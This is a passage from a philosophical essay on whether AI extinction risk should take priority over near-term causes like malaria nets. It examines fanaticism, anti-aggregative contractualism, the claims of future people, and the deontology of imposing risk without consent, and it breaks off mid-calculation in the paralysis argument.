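*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for accepting recklessness, which Wilkinson calls "fanaticism". In the main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or pay for research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that it is better to save the person, but thinks the theories that support this are worse than fanaticism. On some of them, the right choice depends on what happened in ancient Egypt. People also handle small probabilities badly. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint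 evidence when its false-positive rate is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument about Egypt against objections from the philosopher Jeffrey Russell and others.

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. According to Reflective Altruism, the Marquis de Condorcet put the cut-off at around 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel at 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Beckstead and Thomas object that any outcome can fall below the cut-off if described in enough detail. Ten happy years, for example, could unfold in countless ways, each with a tiny probability. A better version ignores only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

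### Whether AI risk is a long shot

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is several per cent, it is far above all these cut-offs, and a government that takes it seriously is not giving in to Pascal's mugger. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, though the risk of dying is about one in a million. They cautiously estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is still ten times Borel's cut-off.

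At the rate needed to match the best health charities, 1 in 40,000 per $1 billion, a single gift of $5,000 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 8 billion. Borel would ignore such a chance, but Monton would not. If 200,000 donors each ignored it, they would together withhold $1 billion and forgo a reduction of 1 in 40,000. Applying a cut-off to each gift separately can therefore lead a group to neglect something that matters to all its members.

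Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes tiny probabilities from tiny differences in probability. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. Similarly, a donor who thinks the risk from AI is 5% already considers survival likely, not a one-in-8-billion chance, and the gift makes it slightly more likely. Since survival and catastrophe are both real possibilities, a rule that ignores only improbable outcomes would ignore neither.

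Tarsney expects people who dislike long shots to dislike this gift too. But he proves that no theory can fully accommodate that dislike without giving up at least one very plausible principle, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. He suggests that people who find fanaticism hard to accept should allow for cases where neither option is preferable. A small donor who prefers mosquito nets could take that view without denying that governments should act on a 5% risk.

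### Claiming only a "nontrivial" probability

The objection to tiny probabilities is stronger when the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on an unlikely future. The argument from the size of the future, for example, depends on the time of perils ending. Thorstad doubts that it will end, but some defenders reply that an end only has to be possible. Chappell says that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

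In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and complains that it replaces evidence with an invented number. Anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would not give it a 1% chance. There are countless such scenarios, and most must be very improbable because they can't all be true together. The defenders' own scenario, the time of perils, combines several bold claims, including that the risk will fall to perhaps a ten-thousandth of its present level within a few centuries and then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks it is not obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

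He adds that repeating the move quickly shrinks the combined probability. Someone who gives a 1% probability each to a safe future, a vast population and the correctness of fanaticism must give all three together a probability of only one in a million, if they are independent.

Chappell replies that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't assume his starting point is the default. He thinks it is overconfident to dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI might greatly improve safety. He also says that a house fire is worth insuring against even though it, too, is unlikely.

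The project's expected value depends heavily on the probability of a much safer future. In Thorstad's model, a project that halves a 20% risk this century is worth half a century of human existence if the risk stays at 20%, and 1,000 centuries if it later falls to 0.01%. A 1% chance of the safer future adds 10 centuries to the project's expected value, while a chance of one in 100,000 adds only a hundredth of a century. At a chance of about 1 in 2,000, the safer future adds half a century, as much as the project would be worth without it. Defenders therefore need an argument that the probability of a safe future is well above 1 in 2,000, though they don't need to show that such a future is likely.

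## Whether many small claims can outweigh a few large ones

In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a million people counts the same as one certain death. Many moral philosophers reject this. They think no number of people who each have little to lose can outweigh the claim of someone who will die without help. If they are right, it could be wrong for a donor to fund AI safety instead of treating a few patients, even if funding AI safety would do more expected good.

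### The late train and the transmitter room

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a bystander who sees an unconscious man lying in the path of a driverless train. She can pull a lever to stop the train, but this will make all its passengers slightly late. Most people think she must pull it, however many passengers there are. Yet if small harms add up, stopping the train would be the worse outcome if it carried enough passengers. Curran is willing to grant that stopping it might be worse, but denies that this settles what the bystander ought to do.

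Scanlon's best-known example is similar. Jones, a technician, is suffering very painful electric shocks in the room that transmits the World Cup final. Freeing him would cut off the broadcast to millions of viewers for ten minutes. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* explains that a contractualist compares Jones with each viewer individually, without adding the viewers' objections together. Jones can reasonably reject any principle that would leave him in agony, because no viewer has nearly as strong an objection to a principle that would free him.

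One argument for this way of thinking is that nobody suffers the total lateness, because each passenger is only a little late. The philosopher John Taurek took the point much further in 1977. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, describes Taurek's example of a medicine that can save either five people or one man, David, who needs the whole supply. Each option is better for whoever it saves, but Taurek argued that there is nobody for whom it is better that five people live instead of one, so the numbers should not count.

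Few people hold that numbers never matter, and Scanlon didn't. He argued that a rescuer who can save either one person or two should save the two. Otherwise the second of the two could complain that the rescuer had ignored their presence.

Philosophers describe these disputes in terms of complaints. A person has a complaint against an option if another option would be better for them, and the more they stand to lose, the stronger the complaint. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, sorts theories by whether any number of people facing a lesser harm should ever take priority over one person facing a greater one. A large enough number always should on a fully aggregative view, and never should on a non-aggregative view. On a partially aggregative view, it depends on how close the harms are. Saving ten people from severe disability can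 take priority over saving one from death, but curing any number of headaches can't. A complaint strong enough to count against a greater one is called "relevant".

These views can conflict with longtermism even when nothing is uncertain. Heikkinen imagines that Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will cure at least a million people of minor ailments over several hundred years. Anyone who thinks that no number of minor ailments can outweigh a death will tell her to save the life.

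Greaves and MacAskill argue that ordinary moral limits give way when the stakes are high enough. For example, it is normally wrong to lie, but not if lying to a murderer will save ten people. Opponents of aggregation can agree, because each of the ten would otherwise die. They can still deny that a million minor ailments make the stakes high.

### Ten patients or AI research

Curran applies this objection to AI through a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. Alternatively, he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. His money would cut the risk to five in ten million. The expected number of lives saved by the research is

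100,000,000 × (0.000001 − 0.0000005) = 50.

In expectation, the research saves five times as many lives as the operations. But it improves each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million, which adds about ten minutes of expected life for someone with 40 years left.

On the *ex ante* reading, Arthur should judge each option by people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Each patient's complaint is then about two million times as strong as any other citizen's, so he should treat the patients under a non-aggregative theory. The same is true under a partially aggregative theory, unless a tiny risk of death is relevant to a near-certain one.

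Curran adapts a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to decide whether the citizens' tiny risks are relevant to the patients' deaths. People may give their own lives extra weight, so they may refuse to die to save a stranger, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. A complaint about a lesser harm is relevant only if a person may refuse to suffer that harm when suffering it would save someone else from the greater one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across the road, and he would run a very small risk of being killed by a car if he crossed to help. Most people think he must cross. If they are right, the citizens' risks are not relevant to the patients' deaths, and Arthur may not add them up.

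The *ex post* reading seems more likely to justify the research, because it counts the claims of whoever would actually gain or lose. If each citizen faced a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could then tell the ten patients that he expected to save about 50 other people from the same fate.

An AI catastrophe of this kind, however, would kill either everyone or no one, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. There is a 99.99995% chance that the research will make no difference to anybody. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints of death but discounts each by 99.99995%, which leaves them as weak as before. Arthur can't tell the patients that other people will die if he treats them, because he is almost certain that nobody will.

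On both readings, Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients. Many critics of the priority claim say only that donors are free to support other causes. Curran's conclusion goes further, implying that a donor who funds the research instead of the operations acts wrongly. But it applies only where somebody with a much stronger claim needs the same money. It also concerns duties to help others, so it doesn't count against people paying for research to protect themselves.

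The argument is weakest where it treats separate and shared risks differently. Both versions of the research save 50 lives in expectation, yet on the ex post reading Arthur may fund it only when the risks are separate. Curran replies that expected numbers matter only as a guide to what people can expect to happen. But the shared risk includes the possibility that an entire country dies at once. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that losing everyone is especially bad will think this possibility should strengthen the case for the research, whereas on Curran's view it weakens it.

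### Flight paths and volcanoes

One objection to Arthur's case is that many real dangers are much greater than one in a million. Curran answers that the size of the danger matters less than how much anyone can reduce it. A donor who lowers a 20% risk by 1 in 2 million still does very little for each person. She allows exceptions for reliable ways of helping future people, such as leaving them money in trust. She also accepts that people who expect to be very badly off might have a stronger claim to even a small improvement.

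Another objection is that Arthur could discount for probability last. He would first decide that death by AI is relevant to death by disease, then add up the 100 million complaints, and only then discount, so the research would win. But the same procedure would rule out almost anything slightly dangerous. Curran imagines a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If relevance were decided before discounting, the passengers' convenience could never count against a death, however improbable, and the route would be forbidden.

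In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a case that is harder for her argument. A city of 10 million people lies beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead cure one dying man, Donald. Most people would expect a government to protect the city. But because this risk is also shared, Curran's argument seems to require the government to save Donald.

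Curran suggests that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention even if they can't justify each project separately. A government that protects enough places can reasonably expect to save lives somewhere. On her figures, however, it would need about 2,400 such projects for a 70% chance of saving even one city, and about 9,200 for a 99% chance. She adds that a strict contractualist can't treat a 70% chance of saving people as equal to saving them for certain, although a partially aggregative theory might allow it. This reasoning could also let a government justify a useless project by adding it to a programme that was already justified.

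She also points out that people know how to limit the damage from many natural disasters. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, so the longer they stand, the more likely they are to have saved someone. But waiting longer doesn't make anyone more confident that an attempt to influence the distant future will work.

This distinction is less helpful for AI. If researchers found a safety method that they knew would work, the only doubt would be whether anyone would need it, as with an earthquake-resistant building. But extinction can happen only once. If the total risk from AI is 5%, even research that removed all of it would have a 95% chance of making no difference. On Curran's ex post view, people's complaints against leaving the risk in place would still lose 95% of their strength. Curran sees this discounting as an advantage because it discourages people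 from chasing tiny chances of enormous value, as in Pascal's mugging, but it looks more like a defect when the risk is 5%.

Curran recognises that readers may take her argument as a reason to reject anti-aggregative theories instead of longtermism. She still thinks the bystander must save the man on the track, and that a plausible theory should at least permit people to work on catastrophic risks. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently allow both.

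### People who might never exist

Curran assumes, for the sake of argument, that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today. Some contractualists doubt that people have such claims if extinction would prevent them from ever living.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end civilisation and rational life, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it could cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because the end of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any particular person, and people who never exist can have no complaint. An AI that killed everyone would therefore wrong about 8 billion people. But if everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered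 as a result, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. The dispute matters a great deal to longtermists but much less to Curran, because such a claim would still be weak if a donor could only slightly improve the chance of satisfying it.

A different puzzle arises if humanity survives but has a worse future. Suppose a government allows a reckless AI project that leads, 300 years later, to a permanent dictatorship where life is hard but still worth living. The project would also have changed who met whom and when they had children, so if the government had stopped it, other people would have been born instead. The dictatorship's subjects can't say the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. This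 is Parfit's non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes as central to later work on duties to future people.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar replies that people can have duties to someone without knowing who that person will be. A builder, for example, owes a safe staircase to whoever will live in the house. In her doctoral thesis, *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns likewise argues that Scanlon's contractualism can include future people and avoid the non-identity problem. These replies are less helpful with extinction, because they work best when the people who are owed the duty will eventually exist.

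Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that "expected persons", future people who are sufficiently likely to exist, have rights now. Suppose a government can either limit the worst effects of climate change on people living 2,000 years from now or provide trivial benefits today. Floris thinks choosing the trivial benefits would wrong those future people now, even if a later generation solved the problem before it harmed them. He compares this with respecting the wishes of the dead, who don't exist now either.

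Even so, Floris thinks the rights of expected persons are weaker than ours. We value someone's likelihood of becoming a person only because we value actual persons, just as we value an opportunity to educate children only because we value educating them. He infers that actual persons have a higher moral status. When two interests are equally weighty, the interest of the person alive today takes priority, so a government should feed people who are hungry now before protecting future people from an equally serious harm. But a future person's vital interest can outweigh a trivial one today. This supports treating the far future as *a* key priority but rules out treating it as the most important one.

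Floris's theory would give people a strong reason not to risk a catastrophe for the sake of slightly better gadgets, but it would give a donor much less reason to choose AI safety over saving dying patients. It is also hard to apply to extinction, because the choice itself affects how likely future people are to exist. If a project made extinction almost certain, hardly anyone would still count as an expected person with a right against it. Floris could avoid this by measuring the probability before the choice, but he would then give rights to many people who never exist.

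### Malaria nets and unidentified victims

In *If contractualism, then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation), Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author use contractualism to compare AI safety with mosquito nets. They extend the reasoning in cases like Jones's to risk. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, while helping Amy would save half a life. Fischer and his co-author think a contractualist should probably help Amy anyway, because her claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's.

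They argue that children at risk of malaria are in a similar position to Amy, because nets improve each child's chance of survival more than work on extinction improves anyone's. They think future individuals have even weaker claims, because any particular one is extremely unlikely to be born. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even one couple could have any of some 700 quadrillion different children. But a contractualist who accepts Kumar's reply to the non-identity problem can ignore these odds, because on that view it doesn't matter which child is born.

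Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety would come first if the danger to people now alive were high enough and donors could reduce it by enough, but doubts that most people's estimates of both are that high. It also considers fates worse than death. Lowering one person's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% might matter more than lowering another's chance of dying from 20% to 10%. In principle, this could put AI first again, but Rethink Priorities thinks such a specific kind of disaster may be too improbable to count.

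Awkwardly, the argument can rule out buying the nets. Suppose a net lowers a child's chance of dying by 0.3 percentage points, and a patient with a rare disease will certainly die unless someone spends $1 billion on a cure. The same money would buy enough nets to save about 180,000 children, at $5,500 per life. Yet each child's claim is less than one three-hundredth as strong as the patient's, so a strict ex ante contractualist has to fund the cure.

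Critics call this the problem of statistical lives. On the ex ante reading, one identifiable victim takes priority over any number of victims whom nobody can identify in advance, even when their deaths are practically certain. In a starker example from Curran, exactly one of a million people will die of a disease unless everyone takes a pill that causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the pill is against everyone's interests beforehand, even though someone will certainly die without it.

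The ex post reading gives better answers in both cases. Child deaths from malaria are mostly independent of one another, so a donor who buys millions of nets can be almost certain of saving many children. But this reading makes it hard to justify vaccines that improve everyone's prospects but seriously harm a few people, since those few would have a strong complaint afterwards. That is one reason Rethink Priorities prefers the ex ante reading, even though the case for nets would be stronger on the ex post reading.

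The table shows how the two readings apply to the main cases, assuming that tiny claims cannot add up to outweigh a death.

| Choice | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Ten patients, or research on a shared AI risk | Patients | Patients |
| Ten patients, or research that saves as many lives from separate risks | Patients | Research |
| One $1 billion cure, or nets | Cure | Nets |
| Donald, or the volcano project on its own | Donald | Donald |

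Few people would accept all of either column. Even a donor who gives these theories only some weight could take them as a reason not to spend everything on existential risk.

Moreno reaches a similar view of longtermism from Taurek's stricter position. She considers a philanthropist who has met any special obligations and is choosing between mosquito nets and AI alignment. She argues that non-aggregation favors the near and medium term once we consider how likely each option is to make a difference to particular people, although it first seems to support a focus on the distant future too. She notes that misaligned AI might never affect anyone now alive, and certainly won't affect people who die of malaria within the next year. Her conclusion counts against basing the priority claim on the far future, but it is a weaker objection to someone who expects the danger from AI within a decade or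 two, when most people alive today will still be living.

### A one-point reduction in everyone's risk

Curran's figures make the research look as weak as possible from each citizen's point of view. Now suppose that a government policy would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%. In a country of 100 million people, the expected number of lives saved is

100,000,000 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 1,000,000.

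Each person gains 20,000 times as much as in Curran's case. The table compares individual gains, assuming that everyone has 40 years left to live. The fourth row uses the reduction in risk at which $1 billion of AI safety work saves as many present lives as the best health charities.

| Option | Fall in one person's risk of death, in percentage points | Expected gain in life |
|---|---|---|
| Operation for one of Arthur's patients | Almost 100 | Almost 40 years |
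| One-point policy | 1 | 5 months |
| Mosquito net, if it lowers the risk by 0.3 points | 0.3 | 6 weeks |
| $1 billion of AI safety work at break-even | 0.0025 | 9 hours |
| AI research in Curran's case | 0.00005 | 10 minutes |

A strict non-aggregationist would still treat the ten patients, or even one of them, because 40 years is far more than five months. A partial aggregationist could disagree. If crossing the road gave Harry a 1 in 100 chance of being killed, many people would say he could refuse, even though the child might die. The citizens' complaints would then pass Curran's test. This doesn't prove that the complaints are relevant, since Curran presents the test only as a necessary condition. But if they are relevant, together they easily outweigh the ten deaths.

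The policy faces a further obstacle on the ex post reading, because the government has only a 1% chance of saving anyone. There is a 95% chance that no catastrophe would have happened even without the policy, and a 4% chance that one happens despite it. Curran would therefore discount each complaint by 99%. Her demand that people reasonably expect to save a life would rule the policy out, even if the citizens' complaints passed the test based on Harry. This demand seems too strict, since it is hard to believe that a government must accept an extra 1 in 100 chance of losing its entire population to save ten patients.

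The policy compares even better with alternatives that also make small differences to many people, as most public programmes do. A road safety programme might lower everyone's risk of death by 0.1 points, a tenth of the reduction from the AI policy. An ex ante contractualist can therefore prefer the AI policy without adding anyone's claims together. For the same reason, a one-point reduction would take priority over a mosquito net that lowered a child's risk by 0.3 points.

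It is unclear whether anyone can offer such a policy. By Shulman and Thornley's own estimates, even their $400 billion programme would lower the risk by less than a full percentage point. A $5,000 gift lowers each person's risk by a tiny fraction of that, and Harry could hardly refuse to save a child to avoid so small a risk. A donor might say that the gift is part of a much larger effort that gives everyone a substantial benefit. But someone funding a useless project could say the same, so the donor would also have to show that the gift adds something to that effort.

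## Whether anyone may impose the risk on others

A company that builds a dangerous AI system creates a danger, whereas a donor who buys mosquito nets instead of funding AI safety leaves people in a danger that someone else created. Many deontologists think this difference matters greatly, and that the company wrongs people by risking their lives without their agreement, even if no catastrophe follows. Someone can hold this view while rejecting expected value and caring nothing about the size of the future.

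### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release a new model, GPT-5.

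The passengers know that the risk is 1%, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. A useful model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver asks permission, while Altman had asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman an even stronger obligation to hold back.

The lack of a reliable figure is the least convincing of them, because the true risk might have been far below 1%. OpenAI later released GPT-5 and several stronger models, and humanity survived, but surviving a gamble doesn't show that it was reasonable. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they hadn't ruled it out. We now know that this could not have happened, but Häggström points out that the people who went ahead did not.

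The taxi case also combines two objections: that the jump is a bad bargain and that the passenger hasn't consented. A passenger with 40 years left would give up nearly five months of expected life to save five minutes, so the jump is a terrible bargain regardless of consent. Suppose instead that the only passenger is having a heart attack, and that waiting for the bridge would add five percentage points to his risk of dying. Jumping is now in his interest. Yet if he is conscious and says no, most people would think the driver must wait. Surgeons need a patient's consent for the same reason, but Bostrom omits this condition when he compares superintelligence to heart surgery.

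### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, written in 2023 while he was working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

Häggström applies the term to the risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. He doesn't give his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He would not object to a chance of 10⁻³⁰, since crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. A chance of one in a million is harder to judge. It amounts to 8,000 expected deaths from a single product, but he hesitates to settle the matter by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous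 loss. He wants developers to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release anything.

A limit that sounds tolerable once becomes dangerous if every developer applies it to every release. If each release carries a 2% risk of extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the total risk over 35 releases is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 50.7%.

| Risk per release | Total after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
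|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, developers would have to limit the risk of each release to about 1 in 1,700. The risk per release may fall over a series of similar models, because each safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe, but it may rise if each model is much more capable than the last. No company can control the total risk alone, because its rivals are releasing models too.

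### Who would have to agree

Aaronson's willingness to take a 2% risk does not commit anyone else to taking it. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaign page, says that technology billionaires treat the world as a laboratory and that "we are their test subjects". Medical researchers need informed consent from every test subject, each of whom can refuse.

This rule is hard to extend to technologies that affect everyone. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, points out that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. If only one person in a million objected to advanced AI, 8,000 people would veto it. The same rule would have stopped railways and power stations. But Hansson thinks anything less should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

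Hansson's theory of risk begins with a presumption that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others. Since nearly everything people do carries some risk to others, he allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. For example, people put up with danger from their neighbours' cars, and in return they may drive too. Under this condition, unlike in an expected-value calculation, gains to some people cannot make up for dangers to others. A factory that poisons one village does not meet the condition, even if the rest of the country gains far more than the village loses.

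Häggström proposes democratic consent instead of a veto for each person. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says nothing like this exists now. He would want voters to decide even if AI posed no risk of extinction, because the companies' plans would transform work and the rest of society.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition would be enough without the other. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people had signed when the statement was released on 22 October 2025, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, later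 listed 134,015 signatures.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports the results of a poll that the institute released with the statement. Of the Americans polled, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His conclusion goes too far because it counts everyone who did not support the lack of regulation as an opponent of the race.

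The poll is still good evidence that American developers lack their own public's consent. It doesn't measure opinion in the rest of the world, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. The signatures are weaker evidence, because about one person in 60,000 signed and a petition records only its supporters.

A real vote would have limits too. The losing side would face the risk without having agreed to it, as would children and people in other countries. Majorities routinely impose airports and taxes on minorities, but most constitutions stop them from gambling with minorities' lives. A vote would give a project far more legitimacy than a decision by a company's board, but probably no vote could justify a 5% chance of killing everyone.

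### Whether driving is any different

The blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that deontologists can hardly oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. People risk running somebody over when they drive to work and passing on the flu when they stop to chat. If deontologists allow these risks, Decker says, they can't object to AI merely because it might kill people. He adds that once they argue about which numbers to believe, they have accepted consequentialism.

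No sensible rule forbids every risk. D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that any action leads to some expected harm, and therefore calls an AI system safe if it does not *unduly* harm or endanger people. But someone can consider how likely and how large a harm is without being a consequentialist. A court, for example, can ask how fast a driver was going and how crowded the street was without weighing the driver's enjoyment against the danger.

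One obvious difference between driving and AI is scale. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) cites figures suggesting that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. The lifetime chance of being in a fatal accident is therefore about 1%, the same as the risk of jumping the bridge. That is roughly 0.01 expected deaths, compared with 8,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

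But scale can't be the only difference. Road accidents kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, and few people think the country should ban cars. One reason is that nearly everyone benefits from the roads, including people who don't drive. AI might bring large benefits too, and Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

Many people might well accept the risk at some odds. But we normally guess what people would accept only when they can't tell us, as with unconscious patients, and most adults can answer for themselves. Decker also argues that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were going to happen anyway. That doesn't excuse endangering people, since every murder victim would have died eventually too.

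Reciprocity separates the two cases more clearly. Drivers impose roughly the same danger on one another, but a few AI companies endanger eight billion people who pose no comparable danger to them. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would die in the catastrophe too, and has nowhere to go to avoid it. Some one-sided risks do seem acceptable. Planes endanger people on the ground who will never fly, but the danger is minute and those people share in the benefits of aviation.

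Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody voted on those inventions beforehand, but people could see the damage and then pass laws against it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. The complaint against AI developers is therefore strongest when the risk is large and one-sided and mistakes can't be corrected. If a developer could show that a release had only one chance in a trillion of killing everyone, the release would cause about as many expected deaths as one person's lifetime of driving, and little of the complaint would remain. The consent argument therefore depends on how likely extinction is, but not on whether the probability is 1% or 5%.

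### Who has the duty

A rule against endangering people applies first to AI developers, since they would create the danger. They should not release or even build a system that carries a serious risk of catastrophe, however much good they hope to do with it. Governments have a related duty, since protecting citizens from one another is one of their main jobs. Only a government, or several acting together, can limit the total risk from competing companies.

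Developers often reply that if they held back, someone less careful would build advanced AI first. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. They think he should still refuse, so that he takes no active part in the killing. The comparison is not quite fair to a developer who would make AI safer, since the trader's refusal changes nothing for the victims. But the developer would need good evidence that it was safer, and would still be endangering people who never agreed to the risk.

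This dispute became very public in November 2026, before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It rejected what it called the company's attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, but also Guillaume Verdon, known as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement for accelerating AI. The signatories clearly don't all object for the same reason, and some may not fear extinction at all.

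A bystander is in a different position from someone who imposes the risk. Suppose a donor can either stop a reckless company from killing 100 people or save 200 people from malaria. The rule against endangering others forbids the donor to do what the company does, but it doesn't determine whom the donor should rescue. Many deontologists would let the donor save the 200. They might give extra weight to preventing a wrong, but that weight would have to be large to reverse the choice.

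The donor therefore has to compare how much good each option would do, with the same doubts about effort and probability as before. People more closely connected to the danger have less freedom to choose. An engineer at an AI company may have to refuse certain work, and voters share some responsibility for what their government permits.

### What people may not do to lower the risk

Deontology also restricts people trying to prevent a catastrophe. In a case that MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop, even though the five will drown. For the same reason, nobody may make everyone else safer by attacking an AI researcher, or by sabotaging a data centre in a way that endangers its staff.

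Some deontologists would make an exception to a moral rule if enough lives depended on breaking it. If they counted expected lives, the exception would apply so often that the rule would prohibit very little. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and a fanatic could easily imagine that a crime would achieve that. A more defensible exception would require near-certainty that the act will save people and that nothing else can. Nobody has such certainty about AI, and violence could easily increase the danger by discrediting everyone who warns of it.

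Another reason not to lie about the danger is that lying undermines the informed consent that a vote on a pause is supposed to provide. This applies both to a campaigner who exaggerates the danger to win the vote and to a company that plays it down.

Laws rely on force as well. Aaronson warns that restricting a technology is itself dangerous, citing the surveillance and imprisonment of the War on Drugs. Strict limits on the most dangerous projects are fairly easy to justify, just as a driver has no serious complaint if the police stop him from jumping a bridge. Monitoring everyone's computers or punishing people for using harmless models would be much harder to justify.

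A ban might also do harm, not just allow it. A government that declines to pay for a cure lets patients die, but one that forbids others to develop it is more like someone who blocks an ambulance. Aaronson thinks the campaigners who made nuclear power so expensive in the 1970s and 1980s did this kind of harm, because they left the world more dependent on fossil fuels. A defender of the ban can reply that people may block an ambulance if it is likely to run over a crowd. This reply is good only if the danger is real, so those who want to restrain AI need evidence too.

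### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that even a trip to the shops may be wrong, given two principles that many deontologists accept: we have stronger reason not to do harm than not to allow an equal harm, and stronger reason not to harm people than to benefit them. Both principles are needed to explain why a driver may not run over one person to save five.

Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people and so changes which children some of them conceive, as in Greaves's example of the old lady. Those children and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. Over the centuries, one trip might cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice that pay $1 each time but also save a life on a low roll and kill someone on a high one. They expect deontologists to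 refuse to roll.

Suppose that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. If the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, its moral value is

1,000 × 1 − 1,000 × 2 = −1,000.

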